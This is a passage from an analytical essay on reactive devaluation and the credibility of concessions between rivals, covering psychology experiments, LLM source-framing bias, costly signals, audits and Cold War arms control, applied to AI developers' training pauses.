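*Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal* (Maoz, Ward and colleagues, 2002) tested whether a plan's source affects how people judge it during a continuing conflict, using plans from real negotiations. In the first study, Israeli Jews read a peace plan that the Israeli side had written. They rated it less favourably when they thought it was Palestinian than when they thought it came from their own government.

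The second study used a plan written by Palestinians, and the participants included Israeli Arabs as well as Israeli Jews. Both groups rated the plan lower when the researchers attributed it to the other side, so Israeli Arabs rated a Palestinian text lower when they thought the Israeli government had written it. One side's reputation alone can't explain this pattern. If Palestinian negotiators simply had a worse record, a Palestinian label should have lowered both groups' ratings.

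Political views also affected how Israelis judged a proposal attributed to their own government, which was dovish, meaning relatively willing to compromise. Jewish hawks, who opposed compromise, and Israeli Arabs saw the proposal as relatively bad for their own people and good for their adversaries, while Jewish doves did not.

The hawks may have reacted out of hostility or made an inference from the source. A hawk who believes the government gives too much away has reason to expect an ambiguous clause in its proposal to be generous to the Palestinians. Similarly, a company that knows a domestic competitor's views on regulation has reason to interpret the competitor's safety proposal in light of them. Maoz and colleagues show that the relevant divide need not be between nations, but we cannot tell from the difference between hawks and doves whether hostility or inference produced it.

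In an earlier experiment by Maoz, from 1999, readers of news reports judged a compromise proposal more favourably when it was presented as an appeal by American officials than as an appeal by Palestinian representatives. This suggests that a third party's name can help. However, the United States is an ally of Israel as well as a mediator in the conflict, so the result does not show how well a third party would do if both sides considered it neutral. The experiment also did not test verification, since the American officials in the report were not offering to check whether anyone carried out the plan.

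### Why an offer might lose value

Researchers have proposed several explanations for these results, and the experiments support some of them better than others.

One explanation is that readers who see an opponent's name on a peace plan assume its vague terms will work in the opponent's favour, and judge the plan accordingly. Peace plans are full of phrases such as "security arrangements", and readers have to guess what these will mean in practice. In their third study, Maoz and colleagues examined whether a plan's source affects how people evaluate it by changing how they interpret its terms.

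It is hard to establish that order from people's answers alone, because a participant who already disliked a plan might interpret its clauses harshly to justify the dislike and give much the same answers. But if interpretation comes first, more exact terms should reduce the effect. For instance, a developer that names the stage, date and size of the training run it is pausing gives a rival less to guess about.

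The divestment results may also reflect reactance, the tendency to want what someone withholds. But students in the first divestment study only ranked two plans against each other, so the rankings cannot show whether they came to like the offered plan less or the other plan more. In the second study, students rated the university's plan lower after the announcement, which suggests that liking the offered plan less was at least part of the effect.

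Loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size, could also make agreements difficult. If each side gave up ten missiles and counted its own loss double, each would value the exchange at −20 + 10, or −10, and both would reject it even though the cuts were equal. But loss aversion alone cannot explain the street survey. All three groups were considering the same loss of American weapons, so loss aversion would have produced the same answers whoever had proposed the plan. It explains the divestment results even less well, because the students gave up nothing when the university sold its shares.

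Another possible explanation is naive realism, Ross and Andrew Ward's term for believing that you see the world as it is and concluding that anyone who disagrees must be misinformed, biased or selfish. A person who thinks this way may take an opponent's satisfaction with a plan as a sign that something is wrong with it. The Israeli results fit this explanation, since Jews and Arabs devalued the other side's plan to a similar degree. But both groups might have done so merely because they knew that negotiators look after their own side, so the results are weak evidence for naive realism in particular.

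The experiments described so far changed what recipients knew about an offer, whereas Ward, Atkins and colleagues (2011), in *Affirming The Self To Promote Agreement With Another*, changed the recipients' state of mind. Participants played a student negotiating with a professor for a greater reward for work on a joint project. Like the Stanford students responding to the university, they tended to think less of a concession the professor had offered than of one the professor had not offered. Participants who first focused on a personal value important to them, an exercise known as self-affirmation, devalued the offered concession significantly less.

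A second study produced the same result and tested several explanations. The effect did not depend on participants feeling more deserving or thinking better of the professor, and neither distraction nor improved mood accounted for it. Ward and colleagues concluded that the exercise appeared to work through motivation rather than explicit reasoning about the offer. Perhaps accepting an opponent's concession feels like a small defeat, and people who have just been reminded of what matters to them are less troubled by it.

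### Whether the source is simply evidence

The main objection to calling any of this bias is that a proposal's source is evidence about its terms. Formal models of rational discounting imply this, and Ross accepted it, as did Maoz and colleagues.

Bayes' rule can show how informative the source would have to be to account for the Reagan and Gorbachev results. The calculation treats the percentages as one careful respondent's beliefs, which is a simplification because they are shares of different groups. This respondent is 80% confident that a plan by analysts is favourable or even-handed (odds of 4 to 1), but only 44% confident after learning that the plan is Gorbachev's (odds of about 0.8 to 1). Under Bayes' rule, the odds can fall that far only if Gorbachev was about five times as likely to propose such a plan if it favoured the Soviet Union as if it did not.

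An American in 1986 could have found reasons to believe this. The Soviet Union and its allies had larger conventional forces in Europe, which would have mattered more without nuclear weapons. But that would have been just as true if analysts had proposed the plan, so a respondent who had thought of it should have rated the analysts' version lower too. Gorbachev's name added only the information that a well-informed Soviet leader wanted the plan. He might have wanted it because it would give his country an advantage, or because it would make a ruinous war less likely for both countries. A respondent would arrive at a ratio of five to one only by giving the second possibility little weight. This is a strong assumption, though not an absurd one, and the survey cannot show whether respondents had good grounds for it.

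The same calculation for the divestment study gives a very different answer. Students' odds that specific divestment was the larger concession were about 3.5 to 1 when they read that neither plan was imminent, about 2.2 to 1 when the university was ready to adopt specific divestment, and about 5.7 to 1 when it was ready to adopt the deadline plan. Bayes' rule would produce both changes from the 3.5 to 1 odds if students thought the university was 1.6 times as likely to offer the smaller of two concessions as the larger.

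This suspicion is modest, since it only requires believing that an institution under pressure will choose the cheaper option about 62% of the time. The design removes differences between authors, but students can still learn something about the two plans from which one the university chose. Students with no bias could therefore have produced the randomised divestment result.

The same objection applies to the Israeli experiments. Participants in the first study rated a plan lower when the researchers attributed it to the Palestinians, although their own government had written it. Given what they believed, looking for Palestinian advantages in the text might have been sensible. The study therefore shows that the label alone was enough to make the same plan less attractive, but not that the participants were biased.

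The effect of self-affirmation is harder to explain by inference alone. Thinking about one's own values gives no information about what a professor's concession is worth, so the exercise should have made no difference if participants devalued the concession only because of what they inferred from the offer. The exercise reduced the devaluation, which is the best evidence in these experiments that some of it was reactive devaluation in the strict sense.

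The exercise could have made participants too generous, leading them to ignore a warning they should have heeded. The change shows that something other than information was affecting their judgment, but not whether they judged the concession's value more accurately with or without the exercise. A role-played professor is also a milder opponent than a company competing for the same customers or a foreign government.

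Researchers could separate sound inference from the rest of the discount more cleanly by using a coin toss to decide which of two plans the opponent must offer, and telling participants so. The offer would then give no information about which plan the opponent prefers. If participants still valued a plan less when it was the one offered, sound inference could not explain the difference. A version about AI safety would need two restraints of similar value, such as a six-week training pause and six weeks of access for auditors, and a coin toss to decide which one a rival company offers.

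Even a clear average effect would not show that a particular recipient was biased. Some opponents are dishonest, and people who have dealt with them may know more about that than an experimenter or a mediator. For example, a study of how pedestrians reacted to Gorbachev does not show that an official is biased if they dismiss a company's pledge because the company broke its previous one.

### How far the results can be trusted

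As far as is known, no journal has published a full report of the two most quoted sets of results, from the street survey and from Stanford. A bibliography from the early 1990s lists a paper on them by Stillinger, Ross and their two colleagues as under review at the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*. The results became known through summaries, including an article by Ross and Stillinger in *Negotiation Journal* in 1991 and Ross's 1995 chapter. A full report would make it easier to check the exact questions, the number of people excluded and the other analyses that the researchers tried.

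The later experiments have a better publication record. The *Journal of Conflict Resolution* published the Israeli studies in 2002, and *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin* published the self-affirmation studies in 2011. Both sets of studies were peer-reviewed, but they appeared before psychologists commonly preregistered their experiments by publicly committing to a method and an analysis before collecting data. Without preregistration, researchers can more easily report only the comparisons that supported their hypothesis.

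Small samples are a further weakness. Korobkin and Guthrie (1994), in *Psychological Barriers to Litigation Settlement*, studied why people turn down offers to settle a lawsuit. They tested reactive devaluation and two other effects in nine experiments with nearly 450 participants in total. If each participant took part in only one experiment, each experiment had about 50 people, or about 25 per group where there were two groups. An experiment of that size can reliably detect only a large effect. Korobkin and Guthrie concluded that considerations other than getting the most value can affect whether people settle. Because that conclusion covers all three effects, it gives only limited support to reactive devaluation.

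There is no known preregistered replication of the street survey, the divestment studies or the Israeli studies. Repeating the survey would not be expensive. If the real difference were as large as 80% for neutral analysts against 44% for an opponent, about 30 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual significance level. The divestment studies would need around 110 people per group to detect the difference between 85% and 69%, and about 375 to detect the difference between 78% and 69%, which compares an offered plan with no offer.

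A modern replication should not reuse Gorbachev's name, because what people now know about the Cold War would affect their answers. It could describe a training pause and attribute it to a competing developer, a university institute or the participant's own employer. Ideally, the participants would include people who assess rivals' commitments. The original respondents were pedestrians and students who had little time to study the proposals and would not have been responsible for the result. Professional negotiators can examine the terms more carefully, which might reduce the effect of the source, but they also have more at stake and a longer history with the other side, which might increase it.

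### Language models as judges

Organisations increasingly use large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to evaluate text as well as write it. If a ministry or company used one to assess a rival's safety plan, the name on the plan might affect the model's assessment.

In *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) tested whether language models rate the same statement differently when it is attributed to different sources. They used OpenAI's o3-mini, the Chinese developer DeepSeek's Deepseek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and a model from the French company Mistral. Each model wrote 50 short statements on each of 24 contested topics, such as lockdowns, healthcare and the sovereignty of Taiwan, for a total of 4,800 statements. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement under ten conditions, which produced 192,000 ratings.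 One condition gave no author, and the others attributed the statement to a person, a person from China, France or the United States, an unspecified language model, or one of the four models.

When the models did not know the source, they mostly agreed with one another's statements, with average ratings above 90%. Labeling the source changed the ratings, sometimes by a lot. The table uses figures from the May 2025 preprint to show the change in percentage points from the same model's ratings when it saw no author. The second column covers all topics, and the third covers only international politics.

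| Model giving the rating | Change when the author was "an LLM" | Change when the author was "a person from China" |
|---|---|---|
| Deepseek Reasoner | −0.53 | −24.43 |
| Grok 2 | −0.34 | −14.22 |
| Mistral | −0.85 | −4.51 (not statistically significant) |
| o3-mini | +0.60 | −2.64 |

The largest fall was in the Chinese model, Deepseek Reasoner, which across all topics rated statements about 6 points lower when they were attributed to a person from China. Hostility to an opponent is therefore an unlikely explanation, and the models' accounts of their ratings suggest another. Deepseek Reasoner rated one statement in favour of Taiwanese sovereignty 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China". It explained the 0% rating by saying that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle, under which Taiwan is part of China.

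Other labels could have a similar effect. Grok 2 gave a statement supporting publicly funded healthcare 95% when it came from "a person" and 0% when it came from "a person from the USA". Its stated reason was that the statement did not match the American system. Germani and Spitale argue that the models assume people agree with their governments, and then judge a statement from the viewpoint they have assigned to its author. They also suggest that developers may have trained the models, deliberately or not, to repeat official positions on sensitive subjects.

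The label's effect depended on the subject. A Chinese label lowered Deepseek Reasoner's agreement by about 23 points on the war in Ukraine but raised it by about 1 point on the war in Gaza, where an American label lowered it by about 1.5 points. The researchers saw no effect of a Chinese label on environmental topics.

This pattern differs from reactive devaluation, and in one respect it reverses sound inference. When people speak against their own side's interests or official line, there is usually more reason to think they mean it. The models in these examples rated such statements lower because they were unexpected. A model that treated safety concessions the same way might mark down an offer because it was out of character for the company or country making it, which is when the offer could be most informative.

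That is only a possibility, since Germani and Spitale asked the models about opinions, not offers, and the models had no stake in them. The models are also old. Grok 2 came out in 2024 and o3-mini in January 2025, and developers have since replaced both with much more capable systems that may respond differently to a label. An organisation that wants a model to assess a rival's proposal can easily check for the problem by submitting the same text once without a name and then under different names, and comparing the ratings.

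## Experiments that vary cost, enforcement and independent audit

A developer whose rivals distrust it can offer to give up more, accept penalties for breaking its word, or let outsiders check its work. Researchers have studied all three, but mostly among strangers playing games for points, members of the public reading about foreign governments, and regulated factories.

### Costly gestures and sceptical audiences

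Theories of costly signals usually treat the cost as a feature of the signal, with little attention to who observes it. *The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) questioned this with two survey experiments on members of the American public about the 2015 agreement in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme. Costly signals pushed opinion further apart, because the people most likely to change their beliefs were those who needed reassurance least. Kertzer and his co-authors attribute this to motivated scepticism, a tendency to accept information that fits one's general outlook and dismiss information that doesn't.

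Opinions can also polarise without bias. Suppose an insincere government would be half as likely as a sincere one to make a concession. Someone who starts out 50% confident that the government is sincere should rise to 67%, and someone who starts at 10% should rise to only 18%. Both have correctly doubled their odds in response to the same evidence, but the gap between them has grown from 40 percentage points to 48.5. They may also disagree about how likely an insincere government would be to make the concession. A sceptic who thinks Iran would have accepted the limits even if it were insincere, to escape economic sanctions, has reason to treat them as weaker evidence of sincerity.

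Asking people to state their beliefs in advance would help researchers tell motivated scepticism from sound inference. Whichever explains the result, it is discouraging for a company that hopes to win over its critics by making sacrifices. If AI audiences behave like the American public did, an expensive pause could raise average approval while barely reassuring competitors.

People may also set a higher standard for friendly acts than for hostile ones. In *Quick on the Draw*, a survey experiment on how Americans read signals from other states, respondents treated mobilising a small part of an army as credible evidence of aggression, but did not see removing even a large part as conciliatory.

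Caution could justify some of this asymmetry in how a government acts. A government that would lose heavily by trusting a false gesture should want to be more confident before it disarms, but that risk does not make the gesture less informative. A better defence of the asymmetry is that mobilising troops is stronger evidence of hostility than withdrawing them is of peaceful intent. A peaceful state seldom mobilises, whereas a hostile one may withdraw troops because it needs them elsewhere, and can send them back later. A company can likewise resume training whenever it likes after a pause. A concession that is hard to reverse would therefore be a fairer test of whether people undervalue friendly acts.

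### Announced steps that invite a reply

In a 1961 talk to Tocsin, a disarmament group at Harvard, the University of Illinois psychologist Charles Osgood argued that the great powers had built up their arms by answering each other's moves and might reverse the build-up the same way (*The Harvard Crimson*, *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'*, 1961). The following year, in *An Alternative to War or Surrender*, he set out a method he called GRIT, for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction.

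The Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), an American magazine, quoted six of Osgood's rules. A government should announce each initiative publicly before carrying it out, present it as part of a deliberate policy of reducing tension, and invite the other side to reciprocate in some form. It should continue for a considerable time even without a reply, and take larger risks only as the opponent reciprocates. The initiatives should vary in kind and place, and the opponent should not be able to predict them before they are announced. They must also be sincere, because Osgood expected both allies and enemies to find out soon if they were not.

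None of the six rules requires an initiative that the opponent can check, although later versions of the method do. Sarah Bidgood, a specialist in nuclear arms control, notes that by 1980 Osgood had expanded his criteria to ten and put much more emphasis on protecting the side that moves first if the other defects.

Announcing an act of restraint could help because an opponent may otherwise miss it or mistake it for weakness. In simulations by Downs and Rocke, misread gestures made tacit bargaining fail. With an announcement, the offerer tells the opponent what to look for and when. The opponent can also compare the promise with what happens, so each kept promise adds to the offerer's record.

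Svenn Lindskold, a psychologist at Ohio University, tested parts of the method in the laboratory using the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals*, Lindskold and Collins (1978) had 32 groups and 32 individuals play 30 rounds against an opponent who followed one of four fixed programmes.

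- A GRIT opponent stated its general intention, announced its choices and retaliated to some extent if the player took advantage.
- A competitive opponent also made announcements, but used them to deceive.
- A tit-for-tat opponent copied the player's last move and sent no messages.
- A control opponent cooperated half the time.

The GRIT opponent drew more cooperation than any other, from both groups and individuals. But in the last ten rounds all four programmes cooperated consistently without announcing it, and by the end players were cooperating about equally whether their opponent had earlier been honest or deceitful. With so little at stake, several rounds of good conduct seem to have been as effective as the announcements, and even to have made up for earlier lies. A rival that lost a year's lead to a false promise would probably take longer to cooperate again.

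That experiment tested the statement of intent, the announcements and the retaliation together, so it cannot show which mattered most. Lindskold and Finch (1981), in *Styles of Announcing Conciliation*, isolated the wording of one message. After ten rounds, 48 players received either no note or one of two handwritten notes from a simulated opponent. In one note, the opponent said in effect that it would cooperate if the player did. In the other, it said that it would cooperate, because that was how both could earn the most points. Both notes increased cooperation, but the unconditional one increased it more, particularly in the last ten rounds, when the opponent always cooperated and the player could most easily have exploited it.

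This result bears on a disagreement about whether such offers should ask for reciprocation. Osgood wanted each initiative to include an explicit invitation to reciprocate. *Unilateral Initiatives* is stricter and counts an initiative as genuine only if no demand for reciprocal action comes before or after it. The more successful note gave a reason for cooperating and made no demand, so it fits the stricter rule better. For AI developers, the choice is between "we will pause if our competitors do" and "we are pausing". The conditional promise protects the company that makes it, but rivals may read it as a bargaining position. However, Lindskold and Finch's opponent was a programme with nothing to lose, while a company that pauses unconditionally takes on the whole risk if nobody follows.

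The size of each step is a harder problem for GRIT. According to the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives Reduce Tensions 50 Years Ago and Today*, Osgood wanted each step to be small and reversible enough not to endanger American security. But a step that is safe for a sincere party is usually safe for an insincere one too, so it is easy to imitate. Bidgood cites a related objection by Wheeler that GRIT has no mechanism to ensure that parties who cooperate on small matters will also cooperate when the stakes are higher and opportunism is more tempting.

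Suppose a developer publishes five embarrassing incident reports, each of which does it 1 unit of harm, and its rivals then agree to a joint pause that it could secretly break for a gain of 20 units. An opportunist would accept 5 units of harm to gain 20, so although the reports are real concessions, the rivals should not treat them as strong evidence that the developer will keep to the pause. They would learn more if the concessions grew quickly enough that an opportunist had to stop imitating a sincere developer before it had the chance to make the large gain.

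### Promises under penalty

A penalty for breaking the joint pause would address Wheeler's objection. If the developer in the example would lose more than 20 by cheating and expected its rivals to find out, it would have no reason to cheat, whatever its character.

*The Effects of Contracts on Interpersonal Trust* (Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan, 2002) reports two laboratory experiments comparing binding with non-binding contracts. When a partner cooperated under a binding contract, people tended to credit the contract, so they had little reason to think better of the partner, and trust was less likely to develop. Under a non-binding contract, people credited the partner for cooperating.

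This reaction is sound inference. If penalties deter all opportunists from cheating, everyone complies, so compliance is no more evidence of sincerity than an offer every opportunist would make. Whether a partner keeps an unenforced promise is more informative because opportunists are free to cheat, but the recipient suffers the breaches when they do.

For many purposes, the recipient of a concession does not need to know the motives behind it. A company may want a rival to halt large training runs for six weeks. If inspectors can read the rival's computing records and a breach carries a heavy penalty, the company can pause in return even if its opinion of the rival is as low as before. Knowing more about the rival's motives would not make the halt any more secure.

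Motives matter more for actions the contract doesn't cover and after it expires. Anthropic's delay did not cover smaller-scale research, and a penalty for starting a large run early would not reveal how the company meant to use its research in the meantime. When an enforced agreement expires, the parties must decide whether to renew it, knowing little more about each other than they did at the start.

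Rivals may trust each other less after enforcement ends than they did before it began. Mulder, van Dijk and colleagues (2006), in *Undermining trust and cooperation*, studied groups in which each member could gain by contributing less than the others. After the researchers removed a system of sanctions, group members trusted each other less than did members of groups that had never had sanctions. Bayes' rule does not predict this, since compliance that reveals nothing about people's motives should leave trust unchanged. One explanation is that people take the existence of sanctions as a sign that others would misbehave without them. That inference is reasonable if someone introduced the sanctions because of past misconduct, but mistaken if the sanctions are routine.

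Parties that want reliable compliance but also want to build some trust could enforce only the obligations whose breach would be dangerous. For example, two developers might attach penalties to their commitments on large training runs and leave the sharing of minor incident reports voluntary but easy to observe. Each could then earn credit for sharing reports it was free to withhold, and a failure to share would do limited damage. No known experiment has tested this combination between rivals.

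### Endorsers who would lose by being wrong

Rival states rarely have an enforcer with power over both sides. A recipient may instead rely on the judgment of someone who knows more. People often say that only a hawk can make peace, citing Richard Nixon, the anti-communist American president who opened relations with communist China. *The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018) explains this saying with a formal model and four arms control treaties. The paper includes no experiment, but its model shows when a third party's judgment should be persuasive.

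In the model, a state spends a share of its resources *m* on its military and its adversary spends *n*. A politician in that state values the outcome at

(1 − m) + g × m / (m + n)

The first part is what remains for civilian use. The second is the state's share of some international prize, such as influence, and *g*, which is high for hawks, measures how much the politician cares about it.

Suppose both states spend 0.25, and a treaty would require each to cut to 0.15. The table shows what the treaty is worth to a dove with a *g* of 0.6 and a hawk with a *g* of 1.6. These values are illustrative.

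| | No treaty | Both states cut | Only the politician's own state cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dove | 1.050 | 1.150 | 1.075 |
| Hawk | 1.550 | 1.650 | 1.450 |

The dove prefers the treaty even if the adversary cheats, because she wanted to spend less anyway. So legislators who know less than she does about the adversary can learn nothing about its honesty from her signature. The hawk would sign only if he expected the adversary to comply, so legislators can infer from his signature that he expects compliance.

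A dovish president can overcome this problem by winning over a well-informed hawk in the legislature. Kreps and her co-authors add that the hawk's endorsement is informative even if everyone knows the president offered something in return. Suppose a hawkish senator would lose 2 from a safe treaty, because it cuts deeper than she likes, and 12 from an unsafe one. If the president offers her something worth 3, such as a weapons programme she favours, she will accept only if the treaty is safe. Her colleagues can therefore judge the treaty by how much she required for her support, and should vote against it if she held out for 13.

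The treaties fit this pattern. Richard Nixon's arms limitation agreement with the Soviet Union passed the Senate by 88 votes to 2 in 1972. Jimmy Carter had to offer more defence spending to gain support for its successor, which he later withdrew after a series of crises worsened American views of the Soviet Union. George W. Bush's 2002 treaty with Russia passed by 94 to 0. Barack Obama's New START treaty passed by 71 to 26 in 2010 after he agreed to a major modernisation of the nuclear arsenal.

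Two treaties from each party are not much evidence, however, and partisanship could produce the same result. Kreps and colleagues acknowledge that a senator who wants to deny the president a victory behaves just like a more hawkish senator without that motive. They find no significant difference since 1945 in how often the Senate ratified each party's treaties. On their account, the doves' disadvantage was how much they had to concede to get a treaty ratified.

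The persuasive endorser in this model belongs to the recipient's side, has full information, and would lose if the offer turned out to be false. An AI developer might therefore convince a competitor more effectively by opening its records, under strict confidentiality, to the competitor's most suspicious security official than by hiring a respected institute. If that official then recommended a matching pause, her colleagues would have good reason to listen. However, the developer would also be least willing to share its secrets with her.

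### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Most auditors have much less to lose from a false report than the hawkish senator does. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants that could cause heavy pollution had to submit environmental audits to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported the truth risked losing the client.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of a reform to this system at 473 plants. About half the plants, chosen at random, entered the new scheme, and the rest stayed under the old rules. In the new scheme, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid the auditors a flat fee from a central fund. Independent technical staff revisited some plants and repeated the auditors' measurements. In the second year,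 auditors also earned more if their reports were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulate matter, fine solids that pollute the air. The repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many auditors reported readings just below the legal limit. Under the new scheme, auditors were about 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it was not.

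Under the old rules, a clean report was weak evidence that a plant complied. Of every 100 plants, 41 complied with the particulate limit and 93 received a clean report. Even if all 41 compliant plants were among the 93, the probability that a plant with a clean report complied was only 44%, compared with 41% for all plants. If the reform reduced false reports on particulates by the same 80%, only about 10 plants in 100 would have received a false clean report, and the probability would have risen to about 80%. A regulator or neighbour who ignored clean reports was therefore right to do so under the old rules, but would have been wrong to do so after the reform.

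Some auditors worked for plants in both groups during the same period, and they reported more truthfully under the new scheme than under the old one. A rival who objects that an AI evaluator depends on the company it evaluates therefore raises a serious point, even if nobody doubts the evaluator's character. The experiment cannot separate the effects of random assignment of auditors, central payment and repeat measurements, because every plant in the scheme received all three. A company that adopted only central payment could not count on the same results.

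Pollution also fell in the reformed group, by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other plants, where one standard deviation is a typical difference between plants. The average change was modest, and the heaviest polluters made the largest reductions. They had a reason to respond because the audits went to a regulator that could punish them, and it punished extreme violations most severely.

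More frequent inspection alone did not have the same effect. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) reports another experiment in Gujarat, in which Duflo and her colleagues doubled the regulator's inspection rate at randomly chosen plants. Compliance rose only slightly. The researchers' explanation is that the regulator was already using its own judgment to visit the worst polluters, so most of the extra visits went to plants it was unlikely to punish. Inspection deters cheating only if the inspected party expects consequences, as the formula for deterring a bluff also implies.

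The American chemical industry's trade association launched Responsible Care, a programme of environmental and safety principles, after the 1984 disaster at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, damaged the industry's reputation. The programme had neither independent auditors nor explicit sanctions. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) compared members with other chemical firms from the late 1980s to the mid-1990s. They found no evidence that membership sped up environmental improvement, and some evidence that members improved more slowly than non-members.

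Firms chose whether to join the programme, so this was not an experiment. Those that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to join, and members might have improved even more slowly without the programme. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to correct for such differences and still found that members' plants polluted about 16% more than comparable plants owned by non-members.

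When weaker performers are more eager to join a voluntary programme, joining can be evidence that a firm is not sincere. Suppose 30% of firms are sincere, and 40% of those join, compared with 60% of the others. Learning that a firm has joined should then lower an observer's estimate of the probability that it is sincere from 30% to about 22%. Observers of a voluntary AI pledge should therefore ask which companies had most to gain from signing, as well as what the pledge promises.

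### Inspection between opponents

The plants in Gujarat were not competing with the auditors or the regulator, and the experiment did not test whether a hostile reader would believe an honest report. *Experimenting with the Arms Race* (Pilisuk, 1984) came closer to testing inspection between adversaries. Pilisuk modified the Prisoner's Dilemma so that players chose levels of armament. In some versions, players could ask to inspect the other player's level before making the move that decided their payoffs, and the other player could refuse. Some versions also allowed a surprise attack.

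Inspection did not make the players honest. Pilisuk found that players tended to deceive each other in the versions that allowed it, and to launch surprise attacks out of fear, even when an attack had virtually no chance of success. An inspection held before the decisive move can reveal what weapons an opponent has, but not what the opponent will do next. Similarly, inspectors could confirm that a company's chips are idle on Monday, and the company could still start training on Tuesday.

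Consistent conduct did more to produce cooperation. In two versions, Pilisuk replaced one player with an accomplice who either matched the real player's moves or followed a conciliatory strategy, and both moved the real players markedly towards disarmament. This fits Lindskold and Collins's finding that players responded to steady cooperation even when nobody announced it. Players in a repeated game can see each other's past moves, but AI developers often cannot, so inspection may be the only way to make their consistent conduct visible.

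No known experiment since 2024 has varied whether inspectors would check an adversary's offer, or whether a third party endorsed it, and measured how much recipients discounted the offer. For now, predictions about how AI rivals would respond to an inspected pause have to combine studies that each tested part of the problem.

### What people do and what they believe

Combining the studies is risky because a change in conduct is weak evidence of a change in belief. Suppose a company would gain 10 if it and a competitor both paused, but lose 10 if it paused and the competitor cheated. It would need to be at least 50% confident in the competitor's pause, so at 30% it does not pause. If a penalty fund would cover part of the loss, reducing it to 4, the required confidence falls to 29% and the company pauses, although it trusts the competitor no more than before. An observer who saw only the pause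 might conclude that the company had stopped discounting the competitor's offer.

Cooperation in the laboratory games doesn't necessarily show trust, because a player may also cooperate when doing so scores well against a particular opponent. The unconditional note in Lindskold and Finch's experiment may have made the opponent seem more sincere, or it may only have reminded players how to earn the most points. Malhotra and Murnighan avoided this problem by asking people why they thought their partner had cooperated, which let them show that cooperation under a binding contract did little for the partner's reputation.

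Surveys have the opposite weakness. Kertzer and his colleagues measured beliefs, but their respondents did not have to decide whether to lift sanctions or prepare for war. An official unconvinced by a costly concession might still respond to it because refusing would be more dangerous or allies insisted. The Gujarat experiments provide the strongest evidence about conduct outside the laboratory, since the researchers measured pollution at working plants, but the researchers did not test whether anyone trusted a plant more after an honest audit.

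If a developer wants its rivals to hold back their own training runs, the relevant studies are those of conduct, which support independent auditing and consequences for cheating. The developer needs evidence about belief if it wants rivals to take its next promise on trust, and those results are less encouraging.

A modern version of the street survey could ask about a training pause and measure both, if researchers varied who offered the pause and whether inspectors would check it. Participants would answer each of the four questions about the pause separately, then decide whether to recommend a pause in return. If inspection improved only the answers about whether the pause would happen, but participants recommended reciprocating more often, inspection would have changed conduct without removing most of the distrust.

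Such a study would need to be much larger than one that varied only the source. Suppose the source mattered as much as in the original survey, where 80% approved of the proposal when it was attributed to analysts and 44% when it was attributed to Gorbachev, and inspection would halve that gap by raising the lower figure to 62%. Researchers would need about 195 people in each of the four groups, or nearly 800 in total, for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. They could feasibly recruit that many members of the public, but it would be difficult to find so many people who advise AI companies or governments on their rivals' offers.

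## Arms control cases: offers with and without inspection

The table compares seven arms control offers that governments received from armed opponents. Six date from the Cold War, and the last is the 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme.

| Offer | Could outsiders check it? | How the rival read it | Response | Later evidence of sincerity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet troop cuts, 1955–56 | Not closely, since Moscow gave no detailed figures | As a result of economic weakness, or as modernisation | None in kind | The cuts were real, though Moscow also hoped to weaken NATO |
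| American halt to nuclear tests in the atmosphere, 1963 | Yes, from abroad | As a serious opening | A matching halt, then a treaty | Both sides kept to the treaty but went on testing underground |
| Soviet halt to all nuclear tests, 1985–87 | Mostly from abroad, and from 1986 with American instruments near the test site | The White House saw propaganda, many in Congress an opportunity | The United States kept testing | No Soviet tests for more than 18 months |
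| INF Treaty, 1987, abolishing a class of missiles | Yes, by inspectors on the ground | Reagan accepted it, while many conservatives did not | Ratification | Both sides destroyed the missiles by 1991 |
| Soviet troop cuts, December 1988 | Partly | As genuine, but perhaps short-lived | A policy review, then a proposal for mutual cuts | Soviet forces shrank and began leaving Eastern Europe |
| American withdrawal of short-range nuclear weapons, 1991 | Mostly not | As welcome | Similar Soviet pledges within days | Large cuts, though Washington later said Russia had not finished |
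| Iranian limits on nuclear work, 2015 | Yes, by United Nations inspectors | Obama accepted them, while Trump called them weak and temporary | Relief from sanctions, until 2018 | Inspectors found Iran within the main limits until 2019 |

Inspection was neither necessary nor sufficient for a rival to reciprocate. The Soviet Union responded in kind within days when the United States announced its withdrawal of tactical nuclear weapons in 1991, although nobody could verify most of that withdrawal. In 1986, the United States kept testing nuclear weapons even though the Soviet Union had stopped and American scientists were running seismometers near a Soviet test site. Much of the difference depends on which of the four questions about a concession worried the rival.

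### The troop cuts of 1955 and 1956

In August 1955 the Soviet Union announced that it was cutting its armed forces by 640,000, and in May 1956 it announced a further cut of 1.2 million. In *Getting Your Message Across*, Bowen (2021) used American government records to study how US officials interpreted these and other Soviet gestures.

The officials had not expected cuts on this scale. In May 1955 an American intelligence estimate predicted that Soviet troop numbers would stay much the same. In January 1956 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles still thought that troop numbers were the hardest thing to reduce by agreement, partly because a totalitarian state could rebuild its army quickly and quietly. If a hostile Soviet Union was very unlikely to give up its main military advantage, a large cut should have been strong evidence that it was less hostile than the officials had assumed.

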